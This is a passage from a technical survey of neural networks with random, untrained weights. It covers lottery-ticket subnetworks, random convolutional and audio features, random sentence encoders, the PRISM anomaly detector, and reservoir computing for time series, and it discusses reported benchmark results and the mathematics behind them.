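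The best subnetworks with no pretrained components had BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, of 29.45 on a small translation benchmark and 17.29 on a larger one. Fully trained transformers scored 34.66 and 27.51. Using pretrained embeddings and doubling the width raised the subnetworks' scores to 34.14 and 25.24.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues extended the theory to transformers in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. A transformer's attention layers determine how much each position in a text draws on the others by multiplying two linear projections of the input, the query and the key. The result depends on the target network's two projection matrices only through their product. A random attention layer already has two matrices in that place, so subset sums can approximate the product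 without an extra layer. In a synthetic test, the error fell tenfold for about every 38 hidden dimensions added. The proof also covers whole transformers, but only without normalisation layers, which practical language models have. It requires larger random query and key weights than usual. When Otsuka and colleagues enlarged these weights in the same way in GPT-2 models, edge-popup found better subnetworks there too.

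Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, gave each connection a noisy gate that could be partly open during the search, instead of simply keeping or deleting the connection, and penalized the expected number of open gates. On CIFAR-10, a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88 percent accuracy with 90.5 percent of its connections deleted. Swin-T, an image transformer, reached 80 percent with half deleted, compared with 87.26 percent for a trained Swin-T. They report that edge-popup reached 88 percent with only 50 percent deleted, but Ramanujan and colleagues' main experiments on CIFAR-10 used much smaller networks, so the results may not be directly comparable.

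Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double-Scoring* that the open problem is how to reliably extract good subnetworks, now that they are known to exist. In their tests on FashionMNIST, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent depending on how many connections each layer had to keep, and theory gives no rule for choosing these numbers. Their method adds dummy scores that belong to no connection. Real and dummy scores compete for a fixed number of places, so the search determines how many connections each layer keeps. This reached 82.7 percent accuracy with 81.3 percent of the connections deleted, and 78.0 percent with 90 percent deleted. Edge-popup with 90 percent deleted in every layer reached 77.7 percent, so the two methods hardly differ at equal sparsity, and the benefit is not having to tune each layer. The main experiments used small fully connected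 networks and 5,000 training images. Large models and transformers remain untested.

### What the mask has learned

These results do not support claim A, that an untrained network's raw output can match a trained one's. If the mask is drawn without using the labels, expected accuracy is still 1/C. Random masks scored about 9 percent in one of Christopherson and colleagues' ten-class tests. Any expected accuracy above chance comes from choosing the mask, and every method in the previous two sections chooses it with labelled examples and gradients. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) applies genetic algorithms to the same search. These can work without gradients, but they still have to score candidate networks on the task.

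The mask can also hold up to 61 million bits of information, all set by training, because it selects 30 percent of 69 million connections. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. As evidence, they found that the weights their masks set to zero had mostly been moving toward zero during ordinary training. When they set only those weights to zero and left the other deleted ones at their starting values, the network did as well or better after retraining. The random weights stay fixed, and the search learns how to combine them. These results therefore support claim C, in which training selects among random weights, but are little evidence of what random features can do by themselves.

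### Storage and hardware

A learned mask can still be a compact way to store a network. As Wimmer and colleagues note, a pseudorandom number generator can recreate all the random weights from a single seed, so only the seed and the mask need storing. For the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork, these take up about 7.6 megabytes. A trained ResNet-34 with the same accuracy takes up 87 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per weight, and would have to be stored at fewer than three bits per weight to be as small. *LotteryCodec* (2025) uses the idea to compress images, by searching a random network for a subnetwork that represents the image.

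The saving depends on how one finds the mask. The subset-sum construction uses about 21 mask bits per weight to guarantee an error below 0.01, while rounding a weight between −1 and 1 to that precision takes seven bits.

Weights that are all +1 or −1 could also simplify hardware, because each unit only has to add and subtract its inputs. But Wimmer and colleagues point out that masks that delete scattered single connections speed up a network only with software or chips built for sparse computation.

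## Experiments: trained readouts on random features for images, sound, text and tables

Ideally, a test of random features on real data fits the same readout to the raw inputs, to the features of an untrained network, and to the features of the same network after training. Comparing the first two results shows how much the random layers add, and comparing the last two shows how much training adds. Some studies leave out one of the three.

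*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) tests random and trained networks on data from time projection chambers, which record the tracks of charged particles. A linear readout on random features scored well above a baseline that always names the most common class. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, this gain was larger than the further gain from training the network. But the gain over the baseline includes anything the readout could have extracted from the raw detector data, so it may overstate the architecture's contribution.

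The number of features also matters, because each one adds a coefficient for the readout to fit. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), one random convolutional network supplied 14,204 features for classifying cats and dogs. Two deeper random networks supplied only 432 and 256, too few to fit a set of randomised training labels even without a ridge penalty. Differences in results between such networks may reflect the size of the readout more than the quality of the features.

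Differences between features don't show up on easy datasets. In *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, the linear networks that did well on Iris and Wine got only 61 percent accuracy on Circles, little better than guessing.

Trained components can also come before the random layer. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports about 99 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear readout on random features, but the random layer received the outputs of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 probably accounts for most of the class separation.

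### Early successes with random image filters

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, built image classifiers from one or two stages of feature extraction. Each stage slides small filters over the image and passes the responses through tanh. It can then take absolute values, normalise the contrast in each neighbourhood, and pool nearby responses by averaging them. They tested the two-stage version on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 training images per class:

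| Steps after the filters | Random filters | Filters trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, contrast normalisation, averaging | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Absolute value, averaging | 33.7% | 59.5% |
| Contrast normalisation, averaging | 19.6% | 31.0% |
| Averaging only | 8.8% | 29.7% |

Training the filters added less than two points with all the steps in place, but 26 without contrast normalisation. Taking the absolute value matters because a filter sliding over a texture gives positive and negative responses, which would otherwise cancel when averaged. In the best architecture, hand-designed filters scored 55.8 percent, worse than random ones.

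Random filters have an advantage on Caltech-101 because 30 images per class are too few to train good filters. Jarrett and colleagues therefore repeated the test on NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, with up to 4,860 training images per class. With few labelled images, random filters did about as well as trained ones. As more images were added, the trained network's error fell to 5.6 percent, while the error with random filters stayed high. The lecture slides *Neural networks*, which reproduce these results, add that the choice of architecture also matters less when each class has plenty of data.

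### Why convolution and pooling help

Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained part of this success mathematically. They analysed a unit that applies one filter at every position in an image region, squares the responses and adds them up. Suppose the filter wraps around at the edges of the region. Write F(k) for the filter's amplitude at spatial frequency k and X(k) for the region's, scaled so that the squares of the X(k) add up to the region's squared length. The unit's activation is then

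Σₖ |F(k)|²|X(k)|².

For a region of length 1, this is a weighted average of |F(k)|². It is largest when all the weight falls on the filter's strongest frequency, which happens when the region is a regular grating of light and dark stripes. (Saxe and colleagues assume that this frequency isn't zero, because a frequency of zero would mean uniform brightness.) Sliding the grating sideways changes its phase but not the amplitudes |X(k)|, so the activation stays the same. The unit is therefore selective for frequency and tolerant to shifts, whether its filter is trained or random.

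The theorem identifies the input that activates a unit most, but not how much more strongly the unit responds to it than to other inputs. If |F(k)|² is 9 at the strongest frequency and 8.4 at the next, the unit responds almost equally to both. Real networks also don't wrap their filters around the edges. Saxe and colleagues bound the error this causes, but for the 6 by 6 filters and 20 by 20 regions in their illustrations, the bound is larger than the maximum possible activation, so their numerical examples are better evidence that gratings remain close to optimal.

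To test the explanation, they replaced the shared filter with a different random filter at each position. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points on a small greyscale version of NORB and by 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. Even without shared filters, the networks did significantly better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which reached 72.6 percent on NORB and 28.2 percent on CIFAR-10. The best random network reached 53.2 percent on CIFAR-10, so sharing filters probably explains only a small part of its 25-point lead over the linear classifier. Most of the rest presumably comes from the local filters, the squaring and the pooling.

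The best trained network in the same comparison reached 59.5 percent. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training, so Saxe and colleagues proposed screening architectures without training them. This cut the evaluation time for a typical architecture on CIFAR-10 from 28 hours to one. They recommend averaging over several random draws of the weights, because results can differ a lot between draws.

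On the full NORB dataset, a random one-layer network with 48 filters reached 95.2 percent. A closely related network with pretrained filters had reached 96.1 percent, and the trained network of Jarrett and colleagues had reached 94.4 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding that random filters fall behind on NORB when labels are plentiful, possibly because Jarrett and colleagues used only 24 feature maps in the second stage, which gave the readout 864 features per image. With so few random features, a readout may stop improving long before it has used all the labels.

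### Random layers in a larger network

Random filters did much worse in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014), which used an eight-layer convolutional network that gets 57.5 percent of ImageNet images right when fully trained. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first n layers at random values and trained all the layers above them. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers, and was near chance with three or more.

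The network of Yosinski and colleagues had more layers than that of Jarrett and colleagues, who never tested more than two random layers. It also had different layer sizes and used ReLU instead of the absolute value of tanh. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training images per class, compared with 30 in the Caltech-101 experiments. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the trained networks in the earlier study overfitted their small dataset, which made random filters look better by comparison. The NORB results fit this explanation.

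The collapse to chance may reflect failed training rather than a lack of information in the features. With three random layers, the training loss failed to converge, and Yosinski and colleagues say that other settings might do much better. When they trained the whole network, with no frozen layers, it also converged poorly and stayed at chance on 5 to 100 images per class, although it reached 38 percent with 250.

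In the neural network prior kernel experiments, features from untrained ResNet-18 networks, which are much deeper, gave accuracy far above chance on ImageNet. Several random layers therefore don't necessarily destroy the information a readout uses. Yosinski and colleagues' experiment shows only that one particular network could not be trained on top of three random layers, not that such layers are useless.

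### Image classification today

Untrained features still do much worse than trained ones on ordinary image classification. On ImageNet, a linear readout on untrained ResNet-18 features scored almost 60 points below the trained network. Learning the distribution of the random weights, as HalfNet does, can narrow such gaps, but the weights are then no longer untrained.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small example. It compares a small convolutional network's features before and after training on images of cats and automobiles, using a two-dimensional map meant to keep similar images close together. An image's nearest neighbour on the map belonged to the same class 62 percent of the time before training and 78 percent after. The map distorts distances, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a readout could classify images from all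 16 features.

Fixed features can also make a network more sensitive to wrong labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and 1,400 automobiles with random labels, then tested them on new cats and dogs. With fixed random filters, the test error eventually rose as the readout fitted the random labels, so stopping early was better. Small or shallow trained networks had the same problem. Large, deep trained networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted every random label, and got little worse afterward.

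Fixed features can avoid this problem. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed kernel methods on artificial data in which the correct label follows a linear rule. Whether early stopping helps depends on the balance between the kernel's linear part, which learns the rule, and its higher-order part, which fits the random labels. At one balance, a kernel that fits all the labels has a lower error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. It is not yet known how deep networks arrive at features that behave similarly.

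### Music and everyday sounds

In *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification*, Pons and Serra (2018) passed each recording through random convolutional networks and averaged each filter's responses over the recording. They fitted standard classifiers to these averages and to MFCCs, a widely used hand-designed summary of a sound's spectrum.

| Task | MFCCs | Best random network | Trained network |
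|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre, 10 classes | 53.4% | 59.7% | 82.1% |
| Ballroom rhythm, 13 classes | 63.3% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Urban sounds, 10 classes | 65.5% | 70.7% | 73.0% |

The scores for the trained networks come from other studies with different architectures, so the differences in the table don't isolate the effect of training. The trained genre network had also learned from a much larger music collection, and the urban sound network reached 79 percent when its training data included altered copies of the recordings. The comparison with MFCCs favors the random networks, because the best of them supplied about 3,500 features and the MFCC summary only 120.

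The ballroom result depends on an architecture designed for rhythm. The network first averages over all frequencies, which leaves a curve of the sound's energy over time. Random filters about 0.7 to 3.5 seconds long then slide along this curve. As with the gratings, each filter responds more strongly to some periodic patterns than to others, and averaging over time makes the exact position of the beat unimportant. Random filters are probably enough here because the architecture removes most of what doesn't matter for tempo.

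Pons and Serra also found that batch normalisation can leak labels into random features. When it uses the statistics of the current batch, each recording's features depend on the other recordings in the batch. If the files are sorted by genre, every batch can contain a single genre, and the shared normalisation then carries information about the label. In their tests, accuracy was highest when each genre exactly filled a batch. They left batch normalisation out of their main experiments for this reason.

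### Sentences

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) applies the method to sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. All its encoders start from pretrained word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. The simplest multiplies each word's vector by a random matrix and pools the results, for example by averaging them. The other two are random recurrent networks, which process the words in order. Only a logistic regression readout is trained on the task.

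Their trained rivals were SkipThought, which took about a month to train on predicting neighbouring sentences, and InferSent, trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled. Four of the ten test tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Pooled word vectors | Best random encoder | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 77.3% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Product reviews | 78.6% | 80.0% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
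| Question type | 81.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| Entailment | 78.7% | 83.1% | 84.1% | 79.5% |

Averaged over all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. SkipThought used older word embeddings, which may explain its low score.

The pooled word vectors have 300 dimensions and the random encoders 4,096, so Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random projection of the same size. Making the random encoders larger helped on most tasks. With 24,576 features, an echo state network reached 92.2 percent on question type, compared with 90.6 percent for InferSent after a random projection to the same size. At the original size, the echo state network was the best of the three random encoders on eight of the ten tasks, but it also had the most settings to tune.

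In further tests, the random encoders did best on tasks that depend mainly on which words occur. A readout on the pooled random projection could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 93.5 percent for InferSent. Pooling discards word order, so the same encoder scored 49.8 percent on detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, about the 50 percent expected from guessing. The echo state network reached 62.9 percent on this task, and SkipThought reached 69.4 percent.

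These results compare ways of combining pretrained word vectors, which already encode information about meaning, so they provide little evidence about random networks that start from raw text. The comparison also doesn't extend to current language models, because InferSent dates from 2017 and SkipThought from 2015.

### Anomaly detection in tables

An anomaly detector flags unusual cases, often with only normal ones for comparison. Training is less useful here than in classification, because no examples show which differences matter. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* with PRISM, a detector built on random features.

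For tables of numbers, PRISM uses a single random layer of 512 units. Half the units go through batch normalisation, with statistics from the normal data. The other half go through instance normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an example's own activations and divides by their standard deviation. This brings out relative patterns but removes overall size, which can itself indicate an anomaly. Using instance normalisation on all units lowered the score by almost six points. The last step is LeakyReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

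PRISM then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features over the normal data. The anomaly score of a new example with features z is

√((z − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z − μ)),

where λ is a small constant that steadies the matrix inverse. With λ = 0, this is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far z lies from the mean relative to how much normal data vary in that direction. The mean and covariance take the place of a readout here, and fitting them requires no labelled anomalies.

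The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal case. Guessing gives 50 percent. Over 47 datasets from the benchmark ADBench, PRISM had the highest mean AUROC of 15 detectors:

| Detector | How it works | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Random features, Mahalanobis distance | 86.4% |
| DTE-NP | Nearest neighbours, no neural network | 86.3% |
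| DenoiserAD | Trained to remove noise | 86.3% |
| LUNAR | Trained network on neighbour distances | 85.9% |
| UNN | Earlier detector with random features | 83.5% |
| Autoencoder | Trained to reconstruct normal data | 82.9% |
| DIF | Random features, isolation forest | 76.2% |
| DSVDD | Trained to map normal data close to one point | 74.8% |

The differences among the top four are not statistically significant, and LUNAR scored higher than PRISM on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (68.0 against 65.9 percent). PRISM did significantly better than the last four detectors in the table. DTE-NP matches the best trained networks without using a network, so these datasets offer little evidence that training helps with this kind of task. PRISM's clearest advantage is its short setup time. Training the deep-learning detectors took 38 to 6,824 times as long.

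### Why the random layer needs a nonlinearity

An invertible linear map, random or not, would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. If z = Mx, every deviation x − μ becomes M(x − μ), and the covariance Σ becomes MΣMᵀ. The squared distance is then

(x − μ)ᵀMᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹M(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

because the M's cancel. The map stretches the data, but the distance is measured relative to the data's own spread, which stretches in the same way. With λ above zero, the cancellation is only approximate.

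A small example shows how a nonlinearity can help. Suppose normal points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and the anomaly is at the centre. The centre is the mean of the normal data, so the anomaly has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and is scored as more normal than the normal points, which all have a distance of 1.41.

The sum of the four features ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) stays between 1 and 1.41 around the circle but is 0 at the centre. With these features, the centre's distance is 10.2, and no normal point's distance exceeds 3.1.

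Yi and colleagues give a different explanation, which applies to anomalies that break a relation between variables. Such anomalies can increase the variance of a unit's input without changing its mean. LeakyReLU turns the extra variance into a higher mean activation, because it keeps large positive values and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If the normal input has a standard deviation of 1, doubling its variance raises the unit's mean activation by about 0.16.

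Their measurements only partly support this. On 44 of the 47 datasets, the difference in means contributed more to the score gap between anomalies and normal cases than it did with the raw data. But the scores also became more scattered, and relative to that scatter, the contribution of the means rose on only 19 datasets. The contribution from differences in spread rose on 40.

Removing the activation function shows how much it matters in practice:

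| Version | Tables | Whole images | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on raw data | 82.4% | 77.7% | 84.1% |
| PRISM without LeakyReLU | 83.2% | 87.9% | 95.0% |
| Full PRISM | 86.4% | 90.4% | 96.4% |

Most of the gain on tables comes from LeakyReLU, as expected from the invariance, but most of the gain on images is already present without it. The raw-data version represents each image location with a 2 by 2 block of pixels, while the convolutional network combines information from a wider area. The network is also still nonlinear without LeakyReLU, because it uses instance normalisation.

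### Finding defects in images

The image version of PRISM passes photographs through five random convolutional layers and computes a separate Mahalanobis distance at each location. Yi and colleagues tested it on 27 categories of objects and surfaces from the industrial datasets MVTec AD and VisA. The method's mean AUROC was 90.4 percent for detecting defective images and 96.4 percent for identifying defective pixels.

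PRISM's pixel AUROC overstates how well it locates defects, because a detector can rank most pixels correctly and still outline defects badly. On images of cashews, PRISM scored 99.0 percent on pixel AUROC but only 73.1 percent on AUPRO, which measures how well a detector covers each defective region.

PRISM did far better than two older networks that were trained from scratch on the normal images and averaged about 73 and 60 percent at the image level. Most of the other methods it was compared with use networks pretrained on large image collections. Yi and colleagues also ran these methods with random weights, which gives a matched comparison. The table shows mean image-level AUROC over the 27 categories.

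| Detector | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| SubspaceAD | 98.8% | 68.5% |
| AnomalyDINO | 98.3% | 77.3% |
| PatchCore | 97.0% | 76.6% |
| WinCLIP+ | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| PaDiM | 94.0% | 79.5% |
| SPADE | 79.8% | 60.8% |
| PRISM | – | 90.4% |

With random weights, all six of these detectors score far below PRISM. Pretraining raises their scores by 14 to 30 points, and five of the six then outperform it. PRISM's architecture therefore suits random weights unusually well, much like the best architecture of Jarrett and colleagues. Adding both instance normalisation and a smoother form of downsampling raised its image-level score from 82.0 to 90.4 percent. The scoring rule matters even more, since replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the ordinary distance to the mean lowered the score to 71.2 percent.

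Yi and colleagues emphasise that PRISM's image network has only 0.33 million parameters, compared with 22 million to 1.1 billion in the pretrained networks. The 0.33 million figure excludes the fitted statistics. PRISM estimates a covariance matrix for 512 features at each of 112 by 112 locations, or about 1.6 billion distinct numbers per category.

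## Experiments: random recurrent networks for time series

PRISM and the random encoders for images and sound process each example separately. Forecasting a time series also requires memory, because the next value can depend on much earlier inputs. A reservoir gets this memory from random recurrent connections, which carry traces of past inputs from one time step to the next.

### How a reservoir works

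The state r(t) of a reservoir is the list of its N activations at time t. When the input u(t) arrives, the state changes to

r(t) = tanh(W r(t−1) + V u(t) + b).

The matrices W and V and the biases b keep their random starting values. Many versions also mix part of the old state into the new one, which makes the units respond more slowly.

To fit the readout, one runs a training series through the reservoir, records the state at every step, and discards the first states, which still depend on the arbitrary starting state. The remaining states become the rows of the feature matrix H, the next values of the series are the targets, and ridge regression computes the readout weights in one calculation. For forecasts more than one step ahead, the reservoir receives each prediction as its next input.

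*The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced this method as the echo state network. Wolfgang Maass and colleagues independently developed the liquid state machine, a version for modelling brain circuits. Its units are spiking neurons, which stay silent until their input crosses a threshold and then send a brief pulse.

In one of Jaeger's demonstrations, a reservoir of 100 units received a sine wave and had to output half the wave's seventh power. The fit used 200 recorded states, and the mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The task is easier than it sounds, because the seventh power of a sine wave is a sum of four sine waves and the data contained no noise.

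### Why the past must fade

A reservoir is usable only if its state eventually depends on the inputs alone. Two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs must end up in the same state. Jaeger calls this having echo states.

Take one linear unit, x(t) = 0.9x(t−1) + u(t). Writing out the earlier steps gives

x(t) = u(t) + 0.9u(t−1) + 0.81u(t−2) + …

With a recurrent weight of 0.9, an input from ten steps back is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and one from 50 steps back by about 0.005. The starting state fades at the same rate. With a recurrent weight of 1 it would never fade, and with 1.1 it would grow until it was far larger than the inputs.

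In a network of many units, the corresponding number is the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. A linear reservoir forgets its starting state exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. The rule of thumb for tanh units is therefore to draw W at random and rescale it to a spectral radius slightly below 1. Jaeger reported that every standard network he had built this way had echo states.

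The rule can fail in both directions. Consider two units without input that follow

x₁ ← tanh(6x₂), x₂ ← tanh(1.4x₂ − 0.1x₁).

The spectral radius is 0.77, but a network that starts at (0, 0) stays there, and one that starts near (1, 0.72) stays near that point forever. Jaeger proved that this cannot happen under the stricter condition that the largest singular value of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, is below 1. In this example, it is above 6.

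Conversely, a spectral radius above 1 rules out echo states only if the input can be zero. Jaeger's example is a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2. Without input, it settles at 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started. With inputs between 3 and 4, the difference between two copies of the unit started at different activations shrinks by at least 16 percent per step, so the unit has echo states. It is still useless as a feature, because its activation is always above 0.999 after the first step.

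### Memory capacity and its price

Jaeger and Haas (2004), in *Harnessing nonlinearity*, state that under certain conditions a reservoir of N units can remember roughly the last N inputs. N is also the upper limit on memory capacity, which is measured using independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. For each delay k, we fit a readout that reconstructs the input u(t−k) from the current state. The memory capacity is the sum, over all delays, of the share of the input's variance that each readout explains.

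Inputs from different times are uncorrelated, so we can treat them as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The N activations span a space of at most N dimensions. The explained share of each input is the squared length of its projection onto this space, and for perpendicular unit vectors these squared lengths add up to at most N.

The linear unit above has a capacity of exactly 1, spread over many delays. Its state explains 19 percent of the variance of the current input but 2.3 percent of the variance of the input ten steps back, even though that input still has a weight of 0.35. A chain of N linear units, each copying the previous one, reaches the full capacity of N. It stores the last N inputs exactly, with no random weights and a spectral radius of zero.

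Nonlinear features count toward the same total capacity. A product such as u(t−1)u(t−2) is uncorrelated with every single input, so it is another perpendicular axis in the argument. A reservoir that represents many such products has less capacity left for the inputs themselves. The split depends on the scale of the inputs. With small inputs, tanh is nearly linear and most of the capacity goes to memory. With very large inputs, tanh acts almost like a switch between −1 and 1, and only about 64 percent of a unit's variance is linear in the sum it receives, if that sum is normally distributed.

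### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a good forecast fails eventually. Jaeger and Haas tested a reservoir of 1,000 units on the Mackey-Glass system, whose rate of change depends on its value 17 time units earlier. After fitting the readout to 2,000 steps, they ran the reservoir on its own predictions. Its error 84 steps ahead was 700 times smaller than that of the best earlier method, and deviations typically became visible only after about 1,300 steps. However, the series came from a precise, noise-free simulation, and errors this small cannot be achieved with measured data. The reservoir was also much larger than the recurrent networks of 5 to 30 units that were usual at the time.

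Their second test compared a 46-unit reservoir with three standard methods. All four had 47 fitted weights and 5,000 training symbols. The task was to recover the symbols sent over a simulated radio channel that blurred ten consecutive symbols together, distorted the signal with quadratic and cubic terms, and added noise. When the noise was weak, the reservoir made about a hundredth as many errors as the other methods. The task suits a reservoir well because it needs only a short memory and low-order nonlinear terms.

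*Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vlachas, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) compared reservoirs with fully trained recurrent networks. Two of the trained networks, the LSTM and the GRU, have trained gates that control what the state keeps and forgets. The test system was Lorenz-96, a simple model of the atmosphere with 40 variables. The table shows how long forecast errors stayed below a fixed threshold, in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

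| Network | All 40 components, weaker forcing | 35 components, weaker forcing | All 40 components, stronger forcing | 35 components, stronger forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 2.31 | 0.55 | 2.35 | 0.60 |
| GRU | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.73 | 1.17 |

The reservoir won clearly when it received the full state, and it trained much faster. It lost when the networks received only the 35 strongest components, although these account for about 98 percent of the system's energy. With the full state, the present determines the future and little memory is needed. With some components missing, a network has to infer them from earlier observations, and training can adapt the recurrent connections to that purpose. Vlachas and colleagues suspect that the reservoirs were too small for this, because computer memory limited their size. (All the figures are for the best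 settings each method achieved on the test data, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

Vlachas and colleagues also split the 40 variables among 20 networks, each forecasting two of them. The random reservoirs needed 6,000 to 12,000 units to match LSTMs with 100.

### Polynomials in place of the reservoir

If a reservoir only supplies traces of recent inputs and nonlinear combinations of them, one could also compute these features directly. *Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) does this without random weights. The method takes the current observation and a few earlier ones, adds all their products up to some degree, and fits a ridge readout. It is mathematically equivalent to a reservoir of linear units with a polynomial readout, because the state of such a reservoir is a weighted sum of past inputs, so polynomials of the state are polynomials of those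 inputs.

Their main test was the Lorenz system of 1963, a three-variable model of convection:

- the current and previous values of the three variables give 6 linear features
- the squares and pairwise products of these six give 21 more
- a constant brings the total to 28.

With 400 training points, the forecasts stayed accurate for about five Lyapunov times. Gauthier and colleagues judge this comparable to published results for optimised reservoirs with hundreds to thousands of units. They did not run those reservoirs themselves, and Gauthier co-founded a company that sells reservoir computers. The method also needs only two observations to start a forecast, while a reservoir typically needs a thousand or more before its starting state stops affecting its output.

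So on this task, a short list of products can replace the random connections. Random weights are enough in a reservoir when the task needs only a generic memory of recent inputs and mild nonlinearity, and many other sets of features would then work as well.

The number of products grows quickly. According to *Causal Local States* (2026), d variables at k time steps give (p + dk − 1)!/(p!(dk − 1)!) products of degree p. For the 40 variables of Lorenz-96 at two time steps, that is 3,240 quadratic features and 88,560 cubic ones. A reservoir's size doesn't have to follow this formula. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) adds that the polynomial features depend on one another because they all come from the same few observations. However, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes that these features can be computed for all time steps in parallel,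 while a reservoir has to update its state step by step.

### When the features are the wrong ones

Polynomial features fail if they leave out the delays the target depends on. If the inputs are independent and the target is the input five steps back, polynomials of any degree in the last two inputs contain no information about it. Even for the Lorenz system alone, Gauthier and colleagues had to choose different delays for different tasks. They switched from two consecutive observations to four spaced five steps apart when the task was to infer one variable from the other two.

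Zhang and Cornelius (2022) showed in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing* how much the nonlinear terms can matter. They simulated a pendulum that swings over three magnets and tried to predict which one it would come to rest at, a task where guessing is right a third of the time.

| Nonlinear features of the position and velocity | Correct magnet |
|---|---|
| 1,000 functions shaped like the magnetic force, with random centres | 53.4% |
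| The exact force terms | 98.6% |
| The exact force terms, with magnet positions off by about 1% | below 50% |

With polynomials, most forecasts diverged to infinity. Raising the degree to five, which gave 6,188 features, helped only modestly. Yet all these models fitted the training data extremely well. During fitting, the model predicts one step ahead from true observations, but in a forecast it predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, so tiny errors accumulate and can tip the pendulum toward another magnet.

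A ring of nine coupled oscillators gave the same pattern. Each oscillator's speed depends on sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θᵢ and θⱼ are the phases of neighbouring oscillators. A linear readout did about as well as guessing when given the sines and cosines of the individual phases, but it was right more than 99 percent of the time when given the exact sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) terms. Since sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) = sin θᵢ cos θⱼ − cos θᵢ sin θⱼ, the first set of features contained all four factors, but a linear readout can't multiply them.

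Zhang and Cornelius suggest that polynomials do well on the Lorenz system because its equations contain only linear and quadratic terms. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gauthier and colleagues also used 62 linear and cubic features to forecast an electronic circuit whose equations are not polynomial. Predicting where a system will come to rest is probably a harder test, because a single error in the predicted path can lead to the wrong final state.

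Ordinary reservoirs don't need a list of terms, but they failed on the pendulum because they needed to see too much of the trajectory before they could forecast the rest. Zhang and Cornelius tuned reservoirs of 300 units to a single starting position and tested them on that same position. Even then, the forecasts became accurate only if the reservoir first received the true trajectory almost up to the moment when one magnet captured the pendulum, which left little to predict. Doubling the number of units didn't help. *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) proposes combining the two kinds of features.

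### Spiking networks with weights sampled from data

Another remedy is to let the data influence which weights the random draw produces. *Random Feature Spiking Neural Networks* (Gollwitzer and Dietrich, 2025) tries this with spiking neurons, which are hard to train by gradient descent because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually changes nothing. The network has no recurrent connections, so its memory comes from delays that differ from neuron to neuron and from responses that outlast each incoming spike.

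For each hidden neuron, the method draws a pair of training examples, favouring pairs with similar inputs but very different targets. It then computes weights that make the neuron respond differently to the two examples, and rescales them so that the neuron fires neither too often nor too rarely. Finally, it fits the readout by regularised least squares.

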